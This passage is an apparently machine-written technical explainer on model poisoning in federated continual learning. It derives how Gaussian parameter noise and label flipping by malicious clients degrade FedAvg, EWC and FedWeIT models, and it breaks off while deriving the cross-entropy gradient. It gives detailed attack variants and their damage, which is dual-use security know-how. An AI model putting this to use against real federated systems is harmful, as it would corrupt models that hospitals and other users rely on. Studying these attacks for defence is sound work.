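# Gaussian Parameter Noise and Label Flipping as Attacks on Federated Continual Learning

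## How federated continual learning works and where the two attacks enter

Federated continual learning (FCL) trains one machine learning model across many devices while the data on those devices keeps changing. It joins two older methods. In federated learning, clients such as phones, hospitals or sensors keep their data and send only model parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. In continual learning, one model trains on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to earlier data, and has to stay accurate on old tasks while learning new ones. *Federated Continual Learning with Weighted Inter-client Transfer* (Yoon, Jeong et al., 2020) introduced the combined problem with the example of a network of hospitals. Each hospital's diagnostic model learns to recognise new diseases from CT scans, and the other hospitals benefit without receiving the scans.

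Because the server never sees the data, it cannot directly check what a client trained on, or whether the client trained at all. An attacker who controls some of the clients can use this to corrupt the shared model. Two of the simplest methods are to send parameters filled with Gaussian noise (random values from a normal distribution) and to train on examples whose labels the attacker has changed. Researchers have studied both mainly in static federated learning, where the task and the data stay fixed. The only experiment that runs both against continual systems is in Trinh's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring Attacks To Federated Continual Learning Models* (2023).

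### One round of FedAvg

The standard rule for combining clients' models is federated averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google proposed in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Round $t$ starts with a list of all the model's parameters, $w_t$, and runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
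2. Each chosen client $k$ splits its own data into small batches and passes over them several times. For every batch $b$ it takes a step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error) and $\eta$ the step size.
3. The client sends the result, $w^k_{t+1}$, back to the server.
4. The server averages what it has received:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

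Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total across participating clients. Ten clients with equal amounts of data each have a weight of 0.1. If an attacker controls two of them, the malicious share of the average, $f$, is 0.2. Some systems send the change $w^k_{t+1} - w_t$ (the "update") instead of the parameters, which gives the same average. Because the average is weighted by $n_k$, a client could gain influence by claiming more data than it has. Han, Park and colleagues (2023) drop this weighting from their own rule for that reason in *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis*.

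Averaging parameters works better when the networks start training from the same point. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits from different random starting points, and the averaged network performed badly. When both networks began from the same starting point, the average did better than either. FedAvg depends on this, so every client begins the round from the same $w_t$. An honest client's parameters therefore stay close to the others, but nothing in the formula forces a malicious client's parameters to do so.

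McMahan and colleagues assumed a fixed set of clients, each with a fixed dataset. They named datasets that change over time and clients that send corrupted updates as practical problems beyond the scope of their work, and a continual system under attack has both problems.

### What happens when the tasks change

In the formal set-up of Yoon and colleagues, each client has its own private sequence of tasks. Each task is a labelled dataset that the client can use only while training on that task. Two clients may be working on unrelated tasks at the same time. Trinh uses a simpler set-up in which every client trains on the same ten tasks in the same order, with ten rounds of training per task. Each task contains ten classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The survey *Federated Continual Learning* (Gholizade, Ruffini and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition,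 which includes systems whose data drifts with no marked boundary between tasks, provided the model must preserve what it learned earlier.

FedAvg on its own does badly at continual learning. When a client finishes task A (telling cats from dogs) and moves on to task B (cows from horses), training minimizes only the loss on B. Nothing keeps the parameters that A depends on from changing, so accuracy on A collapses. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) attributes this collapse, called catastrophic forgetting, to the overwriting of those parameters. Averaging does not prevent this if all the clients' parameters have moved away from values that work for A, because their average has moved away too.

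Clients on different tasks can also make each other's models less accurate, which Yoon and colleagues call inter-client interference. They trained five clients on tasks drawn from eight image datasets. Clients that trained alone with a standard continual learning method reached 74.2% accuracy. When they used the same method but shared parameters through FedProx, a close relative of FedAvg, accuracy fell to 68.3%, even though all five clients were honest. The right baseline for any attack on such a system is therefore the same federated system without the attacker, since a model trained on one machine may perform differently even when there is no attack.

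How hard the problem is depends on what the model must do at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, separate the cases with the ten handwritten digits, split into five pairs that the model learns in turn:

- In task-incremental learning, the model receives the image together with the information which pair it comes from, and chooses between two digits.
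- In domain-incremental learning, the model gets only the image, but the possible answers are the same for every pair, for instance "even" and "odd".
- In class-incremental learning, the model gets only the image and must pick the right digit out of all ten.

The same paper compares methods on CIFAR-100, split into ten groups of ten classes as in the Delft thesis, on a single machine with no attacker. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. EWC and replay, the two methods in the middle rows, are described below.

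| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC (a penalty) | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC nearly matches training on all the data when the model is told which task an input belongs to, but it provides almost no benefit when the model must choose among all 100 classes. A system that is only 8% accurate without an attack has very little accuracy to lose, so a small measured effect there may be due more to the low baseline than to a weak attack.

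### Three ways of keeping old knowledge

**A penalty on change.** Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that makes it costly to move parameters that mattered for an earlier task. While the model learns task B after task A, it minimises

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta^{A}_i\big)^2$$

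$L_B(\theta)$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\theta_i$ is the current value of parameter $i$, and $\theta^{A}_i$ is its value at the end of task A. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one. $F_i$, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, is the importance of parameter $i$ for task A. It is the squared derivative, with respect to $\theta_i$, of the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct label, averaged over the data of task A. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a parameter by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. The penalty acts like a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with a stiffer spring for more important parameters.

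EWC works because it penalizes changes to some parameters more than others. In tests on digit images with shuffled pixels, a penalty of equal strength on every parameter preserved the old task fairly well but left the network unable to learn the new one, while EWC allowed it to do both. In the federated version that Trinh attacks, every client trains with this loss on its own data and the server combines the results with FedAvg.

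EWC stores the old parameter values and their importance values instead of past examples. The original method keeps a separate set of importance values for every past task, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Their variant keeps a single running average instead. An attack can corrupt both kinds of stored value. If the shared model contains an attacker's noise when task A ends, and an honest client saves that model as its $\theta^{A}$, the penalty pulls the client's later training back towards the damaged values.

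**Replay and distillation.** The alternative is to keep training on past tasks. A client can store some real examples of each task and mix them into later training, or train a generator that produces synthetic ones. In distillation, the new model learns to reproduce the outputs of a copy of the old model, called the teacher. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Constrained Federated Continual Learning*, sort existing federated methods by what they keep and find all of these approaches in use. Privacy rules may forbid a device to keep real examples, and Gholizade and colleagues report that federated methods therefore use substitutes such as generators and compact summaries of the data.

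An attacker can damage some of these stores but not others. An honest client's saved photographs and the labels it gave them stay on its own device, where neither attack can alter them. They should work against both attacks by supplying correct examples of old tasks long after the attacker's update has entered the average. A teacher copied from an earlier shared model carries any damage that model had, and honest clients then train their own models to reproduce it. A generator that clients train jointly through the server can pass on damage in the same way. A malicious client may also replay its own mislabelled examples, and so keep attacking task 1 during task 5.

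**Separate parameters.** The system of Yoon and colleagues, FedWeIT (Federated Weighted Inter-client Transfer), divides the model into parts that clients share and parts that belong to one task. For client $c$ on task $t$ the parameters are

$$\theta_c^{(t)} = B_c^{(t)} \odot m_c^{(t)} + A_c^{(t)} + \sum_{i \neq c}\;\sum_{j < t} \alpha_{i,j}^{(t)} A_i^{(j)}$$

The base $B_c^{(t)}$ is meant to hold knowledge that is useful on every task, and the client initialises it from the server's average. The mask $m_c^{(t)}$ switches parts of the base on or off for the current task ($\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry). $A_c^{(t)}$ is a small set of parameters for this task alone, most of them zero. The double sum adds the task parameters $A_i^{(j)}$ that other clients learned on their earlier tasks, each multiplied by an attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}^{(t)}$ that the client learns.

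The server stores these task parameters in a "knowledge base" and sends a random sample of it to clients at the start of each new task. An attacker can therefore corrupt the average that forms the base parameters, as in FedAvg, or place corrupted task parameters in the knowledge base, where they remain available for later tasks even if the malicious client has left. The attention weights may limit the damage from corrupted task parameters, because an honest client learns these weights on its own data and should give useless parameters a weight near zero. Yoon and colleagues found that clients put large weights on parameters from similar datasets (one digit task drew on traffic signs and house numbers), but all the available parameters came from honest clients.

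In that study's tests, FedWeIT reached 84.1% accuracy, against 85.8% for a separate model per task. FedWeIT's advantage shrinks when the model has to choose among all classes, as in the benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues, where FedWeIT ended at 26.0% on CIFAR-100 and plain FedAvg at 25.1%.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Trinh lets the attacker control 20% of the clients, a common choice in work on static federated learning. In the threat model of Han and colleagues, the attacker has full control of its own clients but cannot access the server or see the honest clients' data or updates.

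The attacker sees the shared model because the clients it controls receive a copy whenever the server selects them. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker's knowledge on a scale from black-box (no access to the model) through grey-box (access to some version, possibly an old one) to white-box (access to the current parameters), and considers grey-box the usual case. Neither attack requires much of this knowledge. To send noise, the attacker must know the model's shape, and also the typical size of its parameters if the noise is to resemble them. Flipping labels requires only the attacker's own data.

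Coordination matters more, because malicious clients that agree on a strategy all push the average the same way. The same survey treats attackers who don't collude as weaker. Trinh assumes that malicious clients do not communicate, so each one scrambles its labels differently. Li, Guo and colleagues also describe an "on-off" form of label flipping, in which a client behaves well until the server's defences rate it as trustworthy, attacks for a while, and then behaves well again. When clients learn a sequence of tasks, the timing of an attack also determines which task's training it disturbs.

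An untargeted attack is meant to lower accuracy in general, and a targeted one is meant to make the model fail on chosen classes. Han and colleagues use "targeted" only for backdoors, a different attack in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers a chosen wrong answer. Trinh tests only untargeted label flipping, because the classes of one task do not return in the next, and a targeted attacker would have to choose either one class for the whole run or a new class for every task.

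Unless a study uses a different setup, the attacker controls a minority of the clients, does not coordinate them, and aims to damage the model generally. The server uses plain averaging, without robust aggregation rules that limit the influence of outlying updates.

### The two attacks defined

Let $w^k$ be the parameters that client $k$ would have sent after honest training, and let $\varepsilon$ be a list of the same length whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. "Gaussian noise attack" can then mean any of these:

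- noise added to trained parameters, where the client sends $w^k + \varepsilon$;
- noise in place of the parameters, where the client sends $\varepsilon$ alone;
- noise in place of the update, where the client in effect sends $w_t + \varepsilon$.

The three variants behave differently even when $\sigma$ is zero. A client that adds noise becomes an honest client, one that replaces its parameters sends a model made of zeros, and one that replaces its update returns the shared model unchanged. A result for one variant therefore may not hold for another. Trinh has malicious clients return random parameters instead of trained ones, with a variance derived from the model's own parameters. Han and colleagues describe replacing the update with noise that follows the distribution of the local model.

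Label flipping also covers several procedures. Suppose a client holds 100 images of the digit 5.

- Under a fixed permutation, the attacker chooses a rule $\pi$ that sends every label to a different one, with $\pi(y) \neq y$ for all $y$, and applies it to all the data. All 100 images might become "8", while every 8 becomes something else. Trinh uses this form and draws the permutation at random. A simpler rule would add one to each label and send the last back to the first.
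- Under independent random flips, the attacker draws a wrong label separately for each image. About eleven of the 100 images land on each of the other nine digits.
- Under a flip of one class, all 100 images become "3" and the other digits keep their labels. This is the targeted form.

A permutation relabels each class the same way every time, so a network can learn it as easily as the correct labels. Labels flipped independently follow no such rule. In every case, the client then trains normally and sends the result.

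This last step separates data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data and leaves the training procedure alone, as in label flipping. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the parameters or the update directly. Gaussian parameter noise is model poisoning, since no training example changes and the client need not train at all, although lists of data poisoning attacks often include it. Conversely, Han and colleagues discuss label flipping under the heading of model poisoning. Noise that an attacker adds to the training images differs from parameter noise because it alters the inputs and reaches the server only through training. It leaves the labels intact, and *Federated Learning Under Attack* treats such "feature poisoning" as a data poisoning attack separate from label flipping.

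### Measuring the damage

The measures used here all rest on accuracy on test examples that the model has not trained on, and so on how well it generalises. Following Chaudhry and colleagues, let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on tasks 1 to $k$. Accuracy on the current task is $a_{k,k}$. Average accuracy over all the tasks so far is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

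Trinh pools the test examples of all the tasks seen so far and calls the result cumulative accuracy. When the tasks are of equal size, as they are in the thesis, the two figures coincide. Forgetting is the drop from the best accuracy that the model ever had on an earlier task to its accuracy now, averaged over the earlier tasks:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}\Big)$$

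Forgetting is measured from the maximum accuracy because accuracy on an old task can rise before it falls. If accuracy on task 1 goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%, forgetting is 30 points, not 20.

Here is an invented example with three tasks of equal size, once without an attacker and once with one (accuracy in per cent).

| After training on | No attack: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 | Attack: task 1 | task 2 | task 3 |
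|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90 | – | – | 60 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 86 | – | 50 | 58 | – |
| Task 3 | 55 | 65 | 84 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

Without the attack, final accuracy on the current task is 84%, and cumulative accuracy is (55 + 65 + 84)/3 = 68%. The model has lost 35 points on task 1 and 21 on task 2, so forgetting, the average loss, is 28 points. With the attack, current accuracy falls to 55% and cumulative accuracy to 50%, but forgetting also falls, to (15 + 8)/2 = 11.5 points.

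The attacked model forgets less because it learned less. Chaudhry and colleagues measure this failure to learn separately as intransigence, which they define as the gap in accuracy on the newest task between a reference model trained on all the data together and the continual model. A low forgetting score under attack therefore indicates safety only if accuracy on each new task has held up. For the two attacks, Trinh reports cumulative accuracy and a summary figure derived from it, the average percentage difference (APD), but neither distinguishes what the model forgot from what it never learned.

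## How Gaussian parameter noise damages an averaged model

A malicious client that sends Gaussian noise adds random errors to the shared model's parameters. If the noise replaces trained parameters, it also shrinks the whole model towards zero. Both effects can be derived for FedAvg by assuming that $n$ equally weighted clients take part in a round, that $m$ of them are malicious (so $f = m/n$), and that each malicious client draws its own noise, independently for every parameter, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The formulas below are derived from these assumptions and a few later ones, and only the results of named experiments are measurements.

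### The average after one round

The simpler case is added noise, as Raza, Li and colleagues define it in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022). Let $\bar w$ be the average that the server would have computed if everyone had been honest. With the attack it computes

$$w_{t+1} = \bar w + \xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k\ \text{malicious}} \varepsilon^k$$

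The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. Every parameter of the shared model therefore carries extra noise with standard deviation

$$s = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{m}}{n}$$

Malicious clients that send nothing but noise contribute no trained parameters, yet the server still divides by $n$. If $\bar w_H$ is the average over the honest clients only, the result is

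$$w_{t+1} = (1-f)\,\bar w_H + \xi$$

The noise is as large as before, but every parameter also loses a share $f$ of its value. If a client instead replaces only its update with noise, it in effect sends $w_t + \varepsilon$, and the parameters do not shrink. The average is then $w_t + (1-f)(\bar w_H - w_t) + \xi$, so with $f = 0.2$ the round makes 80% of the progress the honest clients alone would have made, plus noise.

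| Clients | Malicious | Noise in the average | Factor on honest parameters, if replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.141σ | 0.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.063σ | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.014σ | 0.8 |

At a fixed malicious share, adding clients reduces the noise in the averaged model, because more independent draws cancel each other, but it does not change the shrinkage. An attacker in a large federation therefore has to raise $\sigma$ to keep the noise harmful, but not to maintain the shrinkage.

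The noise would also not cancel if all malicious clients sent the same list of random numbers. The noise in the average would then be $f\sigma$, or 0.2σ in every row of the table. Trinh assumes that malicious clients do not communicate, which rules this out. Where the server picks a random subset of clients, $m$ varies from round to round. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and ten clients per round, a round includes two attackers on average, but some rounds have none and some have four or five.

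### Variance and curvature

How much the noise in the average costs depends on how quickly the loss rises around the honest parameters. A second-order expansion gives

$$L(\bar w + \xi) \approx L(\bar w) + g^{\top}\xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^{\top} H\, \xi$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The noise has mean zero, so the gradient term averages out. So do the products of two different parameters' noise, which leaves only the squares:

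$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, s^2\, \mathrm{tr}(H) = \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{2n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the curvatures along the individual parameters. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) bounds the error of this approximation by a constant times the cube of the noise's standard deviation. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes that the trace is almost always positive during training, though in principle it could be negative, which would make the noise helpful.

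Suppose a hypothetical model has a trace of 1,000 and two of its ten clients are malicious. Noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ raises the loss by about 0.025, which hardly matters. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the predicted rise is 2.5, a hundred times larger. A model that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The expansion is no longer accurate for noise that large, but the model is clearly badly damaged. With 50 clients and ten attackers, $\sigma = 0.5$ would raise the loss by only 0.5.

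*Resilience in Online Federated Learning* (Lari, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) derives the corresponding theory for linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, and checks it in simulations with 50 clients and five parameters. The malicious clients added zero-mean Gaussian noise to their parameters in a random fifth of the rounds. The long-run error depended on the number of attackers multiplied by the noise variance, which is the $m\sigma^2$ of the formula above, so five attackers did as much damage as fifteen with a third of the variance. The clients receive new data continually, but the relation they learn never changes, so the result covers a stream of data but not a sequence of tasks.

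### Noise as large as the weights

If $\sigma$ equals the spread of the model's own weights and two of ten clients are attackers, the average contains noise with only 0.14 times that spread, and the trained weights keep at least 80% of their size. Each unit of the network also sums over many inputs, so the random errors partly cancel, while the contributions of the trained weights add up on the patterns the unit detects.

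Trained networks tolerate much more noise than this in some layers. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to one layer at a time of AlexNet, an image classifier. In any layer after the second, noise as large as the spread of that layer's weights reduced performance by less than 6%. In the later layers of a deeper network, VGG-16, doubling the noise raised the largest drop from about 5% to 24%. The earliest layers were more fragile because their errors pass through all the later ones. Two attackers out of ten would need a $\sigma$ of about 14 times the weights' spread to put noise of twice that spread into the average.

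An attack on the shared model adds noise to all layers at once, so these single-layer figures understate the damage. Analog computer chips are a closer comparison because their physical noise disturbs weights throughout the network. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), an unmodified vision transformer stayed close to its normal accuracy at half the default hardware noise but needed more correction as the noise grew.

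When the noise has 100 times the spread of the weights, the averaged model contains noise with 14 times the weights' spread and an honest part with only 0.8 times. The model's predictions then depend almost entirely on random numbers, and accuracy drops to chance. The next round may not help much, because honest clients start from a network with enormous outputs and gradients, and their training may diverge. Readers can therefore infer very little about the expected damage from a "Gaussian noise attack" unless the variance is stated. Trinh derives the variance from the model's parameters, so the noise in the thesis is probably mild, which fits the small loss of accuracy it reports.

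### Why shrinking the model may change nothing

The factor of 0.8 barely changes the predicted classes of many networks, even though it shrinks every parameter. A ReLU unit outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and zero otherwise, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) builds its analysis on this property. If a network has $L$ layers and no biases (constants added to each unit's input), multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies all the output scores by $c^L$. With five layers and $c = 0.8$, the scores fall to 33% of their original size. Their order stays the same, so the predicted class does too. The model becomes less confident, so its loss may rise while its accuracy stays the same.

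This result no longer holds exactly when the network has biases. In the same five-layer network, the last layer's bias shrinks to 80% of its original value, while the part of the score that comes from the image shrinks to 33%. The bias is then about 2.4 times as large as before, relative to the part from the image.

Some shrinkage can improve accuracy. In *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) multiplied the averaged model by a fixed factor in every round, with no attacker present. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a simple convolutional network reached 65.5% accuracy without shrinkage, 70.2% with a factor of 0.93 and 69.8% with 0.9. Two other architectures gained less. The effect resembles weight decay, which keeps parameters small to reduce overfitting. *FedLWS* (2025) obtained further gains by giving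 each layer its own factor.

These experiments do not show that an attack with $f = 0.2$ is harmless. Their main comparison stops at a factor of 0.9, whereas this attack multiplies parameters by 0.8. Li, Lin and colleagues also found that a small fixed factor hurts late in training, when honest updates become small but the shrinkage factor stays the same. A parameter keeps its size only if $w = (1-f)(w + u)$, where $u$ is the honest update. For $f = 0.2$, the update must be 25% of the parameter's value in every round, compared with 11% for a factor of 0.9. Parameters that get no honest update shrink under any factor below one.

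### Many rounds: what honest training repairs

Training by honest clients removes much of the noise. Suppose the loss on the current task has curvature $h$ along some parameter, and an honest client takes $K$ steps of size $\eta$. An error $\delta$ in that parameter then shrinks to $(1-\eta h)^K\delta$. With ten steps of size 0.01, 35% of the error remains after one round in a parameter with curvature 10, and 99% remains in a parameter with curvature 0.1. If a parameter does not affect the current task's loss, $h$ is zero and the whole error stays.

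Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) derived the general version of this rule in *FL-WBC* to explain why an attack on FedAvg has effects that outlast it. An error persists if it lies in directions along which the honest clients' loss has no curvature. In their tests on small images of clothing, the effective attacks left such errors, and more than 60% of the entries in the honest clients' Hessians were zero in most training steps. They studied static learning and attacks that make the model misclassify chosen examples, but their derivation does not depend on the attacker's aim.

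In static learning, an error in a direction where the loss is flat does little harm, at least to untargeted accuracy. When tasks change, a direction can be flat for the current task and steep for an earlier one. Noise in that direction lowers accuracy on the earlier task, and the honest clients' training does not correct it. This is clearest in a network with a separate output layer for each task, where task 1's output layer gets no gradient while clients train on task 5. Hidden layers rarely divide so cleanly by task, and current training may overwrite parameters that earlier tasks depend on even without an attacker.

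Consider, then, a parameter that only earlier tasks used. Assume plain FedAvg, no replay and no penalty, so that honest clients return it exactly as they received it. Under replacement its value $w(r)$ after $r$ rounds follows

$$w(r+1) = (1-f)\,w(r) + \xi(r)$$

Repeated use of this rule gives

$$w(r) = (1-f)^r\, w(0) + \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} (1-f)^{j}\,\xi(r-1-j)$$

The first term is what remains of the old value. With $f = 0.2$ it halves about every three rounds, and after ten rounds $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, is left. The sum is the accumulated noise. Older noise shrinks along with everything else, so the total does not grow forever but settles at a standard deviation of

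$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1-(1-f)^2}}$$

For ten clients and two attackers, this is 0.141σ divided by 0.6, or about 0.24σ.

With added noise, malicious clients still include the old value in what they send, so the rule becomes $w(r+1) = w(r) + \xi(r)$. The old value never fades, but neither does each round's noise, so the parameter follows a random walk with standard deviation $s\sqrt{r}$. Noise in place of the update has the same effect on such a parameter. The table compares the two for ten clients and two attackers.

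| Rounds | Replaced parameters: old value left | Replaced parameters: noise | Added noise: noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.14σ | 0.14σ |
| 3 | 51% | 0.20σ | 0.24σ |
| 5 | 33% | 0.22σ | 0.32σ |
| 10 | 11% | 0.23σ | 0.45σ |
| 100 | 0% | 0.24σ | 1.41σ |

Each task in Trinh's experiment lasts ten rounds. If $\sigma$ equals the spread of the old weights, replacement leaves noise about twice as large as what remains of them by the end of a single later task, even though the same noise was mild in its first round. Adding clients does not preserve the old value, which also falls to 11% with 50 clients and ten attackers, but the noise then settles at only 0.11σ.

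The shrinkage also becomes uneven, because honest training restores the parameters that the current task needs while the others keep shrinking. Scaling all the weights of a bias-free network by the same factor leaves its predictions unchanged, but scaling only some of the weights in a layer changes how the layer combines its inputs, which can change the predicted class. An old task's output layer is an exception if it has no biases. All of its weights shrink together, so the order of its scores stays the same until the noise is large enough relative to the weights to change it.

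Even so, Trinh measured only a small drop in cumulative accuracy, possibly because ordinary forgetting had already destroyed most of what the recursion would erase. The thesis reports accuracy but not the parameters, so its results can't show whether this explanation is right.

The random walk may explain how a small $\sigma$ can do great damage over many rounds. In Han and colleagues' experiment with static learning, attackers sent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of their updates for 100 rounds, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 without a defense ended at 32.7%. With two attackers among ten participants per round, each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.007 to the averaged model. Over 100 rounds, this would have grown to 0.07 in directions that honest training leaves unchanged.

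Even when the task stays the same, further training can fail to repair all the damage. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) disturbed networks once, early in training, then continued training them. Larger disturbances tended to lead to lower final accuracy, with correlations of about −0.7. The speed of repair also depends on the step size. Lari and colleagues found, in both theory and simulation, that smaller steps always lowered the long-run error in their regression when there was no attack, but that very small steps raised it under attack because honest clients removed too little of the noise before more arrived. In one of their settings, the best step size was about 0.03.

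### What an EWC penalty adds

EWC gives honest clients a reason to restore parameters that the current task does not use. If such a parameter has importance $F_i$ and reference value $\theta^*_i$, each training step moves it a fraction $\eta\lambda F_i$ of the way back to the reference (assuming that this fraction lies between zero and one). After $K$ steps, a share $\rho = (1-\eta\lambda F_i)^K$ of the gap remains. Under replacement, the recursion becomes

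$$w(r+1) = (1-f)\,\big[\theta^*_i + \rho\,(w(r) - \theta^*_i)\big] + \xi(r)$$

Its average no longer falls to zero but settles at

$$\frac{(1-f)(1-\rho)}{1-(1-f)\rho}\;\theta^*_i$$

With $f = 0.2$ and a penalty that closes half the gap in each round ($\rho = 0.5$), the parameter keeps two thirds of its reference value. It keeps 29% if the penalty closes only a tenth of the gap, and 80% if the penalty is very strong, which is the maximum when a fifth of the average is missing. If the attack adds noise instead, the penalty stops the random walk and keeps the parameter centred on its reference, with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. In the ten-client example, this is 0.16σ for $\rho = 0.5$.

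EWC most strongly protects the parameters where a change would most increase the old task's loss, because near a minimum $F_i$ approximates the curvature of that loss. *Hessian Aware Low-Rank Perturbation for Order-Robust Continual Learning* (2023) proves a curvature-based bound for a continual learner on a single machine. If the network has converged, changing one layer's weights alters the loss by at most half the size of that layer's Hessian times the squared size of the change, plus a remainder that matters only for large changes. The bound applies whether later training or an attacker caused the change.

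This assumes that $\theta^*_i$ is correct. If clients saved it during the attack, the penalty instead pulls the parameter toward a corrupted value. The noise also distorts the importance values, because clients compute them on the same model, but it is hard to predict whether it raises or lowers them.

The severity depends on which copy of the model the client saves. The shared model it receives after the last round of a task contains that round's noise and, under replacement, is also missing that fifth. If the client instead saves its own parameters after local training, the training has already partly undone both effects.

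How well EWC limits the decay also depends on whether new references replace old ones. Suppose a system keeps a single reference per parameter, as in the formula Trinh gives, and clients copy it from the shared model at the end of every task. With a very strong penalty, a parameter that only task 1 used falls to 80% of its value during task 2. Clients save that as the new reference, and the parameter falls to 64% of its original value during task 3. After ten tasks, 13% is left. Without a penalty, the same loss takes nine rounds, so EWC slows the decay from 20% per round to 20% per task but does not stop it.

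The original form of EWC avoids most of this because it keeps a separate reference for every past task. The penalties for tasks 1 and 2 pull a parameter towards an average of the two references, weighted by importance. If the parameter's importance was 10 for task 1 and 0.1 for task 2, the older reference gets 99% of the weight, and the damage from task 2 has little effect. But noise that entered during task 1 remains in the older reference permanently.

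### Lost accuracy and lost generalisation

A fall in test accuracy does not by itself mean that a model generalises worse. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. The attacker draws the noise without reference to either set of examples, so the second-order formula applies to both, and the expected change in the gap is

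$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^2\,\big[\mathrm{tr}(H_{\text{test}}) - \mathrm{tr}(H_{\text{train}})\big]$$

If the training and test losses have similar curvature, noise raises both by about the same amount and the gap between them barely changes. The accuracy gap can even shrink. For example, a model with 99% training and 80% test accuracy might fall to 60% and 55% under attack, which narrows the gap from 19 points to 5 even though the model is much worse. Noise strong enough to make predictions no better than guessing removes the gap. Trinh's accuracy figures come from test examples, so they measure how useful the attacked model is but do not distinguish a worse fit to the training data from worse generalisation.

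Repeated noise may also change which minimum the honest clients reach. Cheng and colleagues list noise injection as a common training aid that favours flat minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss only slightly. A weak attack could conceivably have a similar effect and so limit its own damage, although its noise is added once per round, after the honest training is done, rather than during individual training steps.

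A flat minimum does not guarantee good generalisation either. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the symmetries of ReLU networks allow equivalent models with arbitrarily sharper minima. In a network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. The curvature along the second layer's weights becomes 100 times larger, so the same noise in those weights raises the loss 100 times as much. The two networks generalise identically, but the rescaled one is far more vulnerable to this attack.

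Scaling the noise to each weight's size avoids that problem, and Cheng and colleagues measure sharpness this way. In their comparisons, sharpness at larger perturbations often explained differences in generalisation much better than curvature at a single point, and it worked best when combined with a measure of the model's complexity. A model's sensitivity to Gaussian noise is therefore only weak evidence, on its own, of how well it generalises. Clients may not be able to measure the generalisation gap directly for earlier tasks, because this requires training examples they no longer have.

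## How flipped labels change what the model learns and remembers

Gaussian noise pushes parameters in random directions that partly cancel in the average. A client that trains on flipped labels sends the result of ordinary training, so its error moves the shared model towards a wrong answer for the images the attacker relabelled. Whether the model learns that answer depends mainly on how many other clients hold the same class with correct labels, and there may be very few when tasks change.

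### The gradient of a wrong label

A classifier computes one score $o_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{o_j}}$$

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, derive its gradient with respect to each score:

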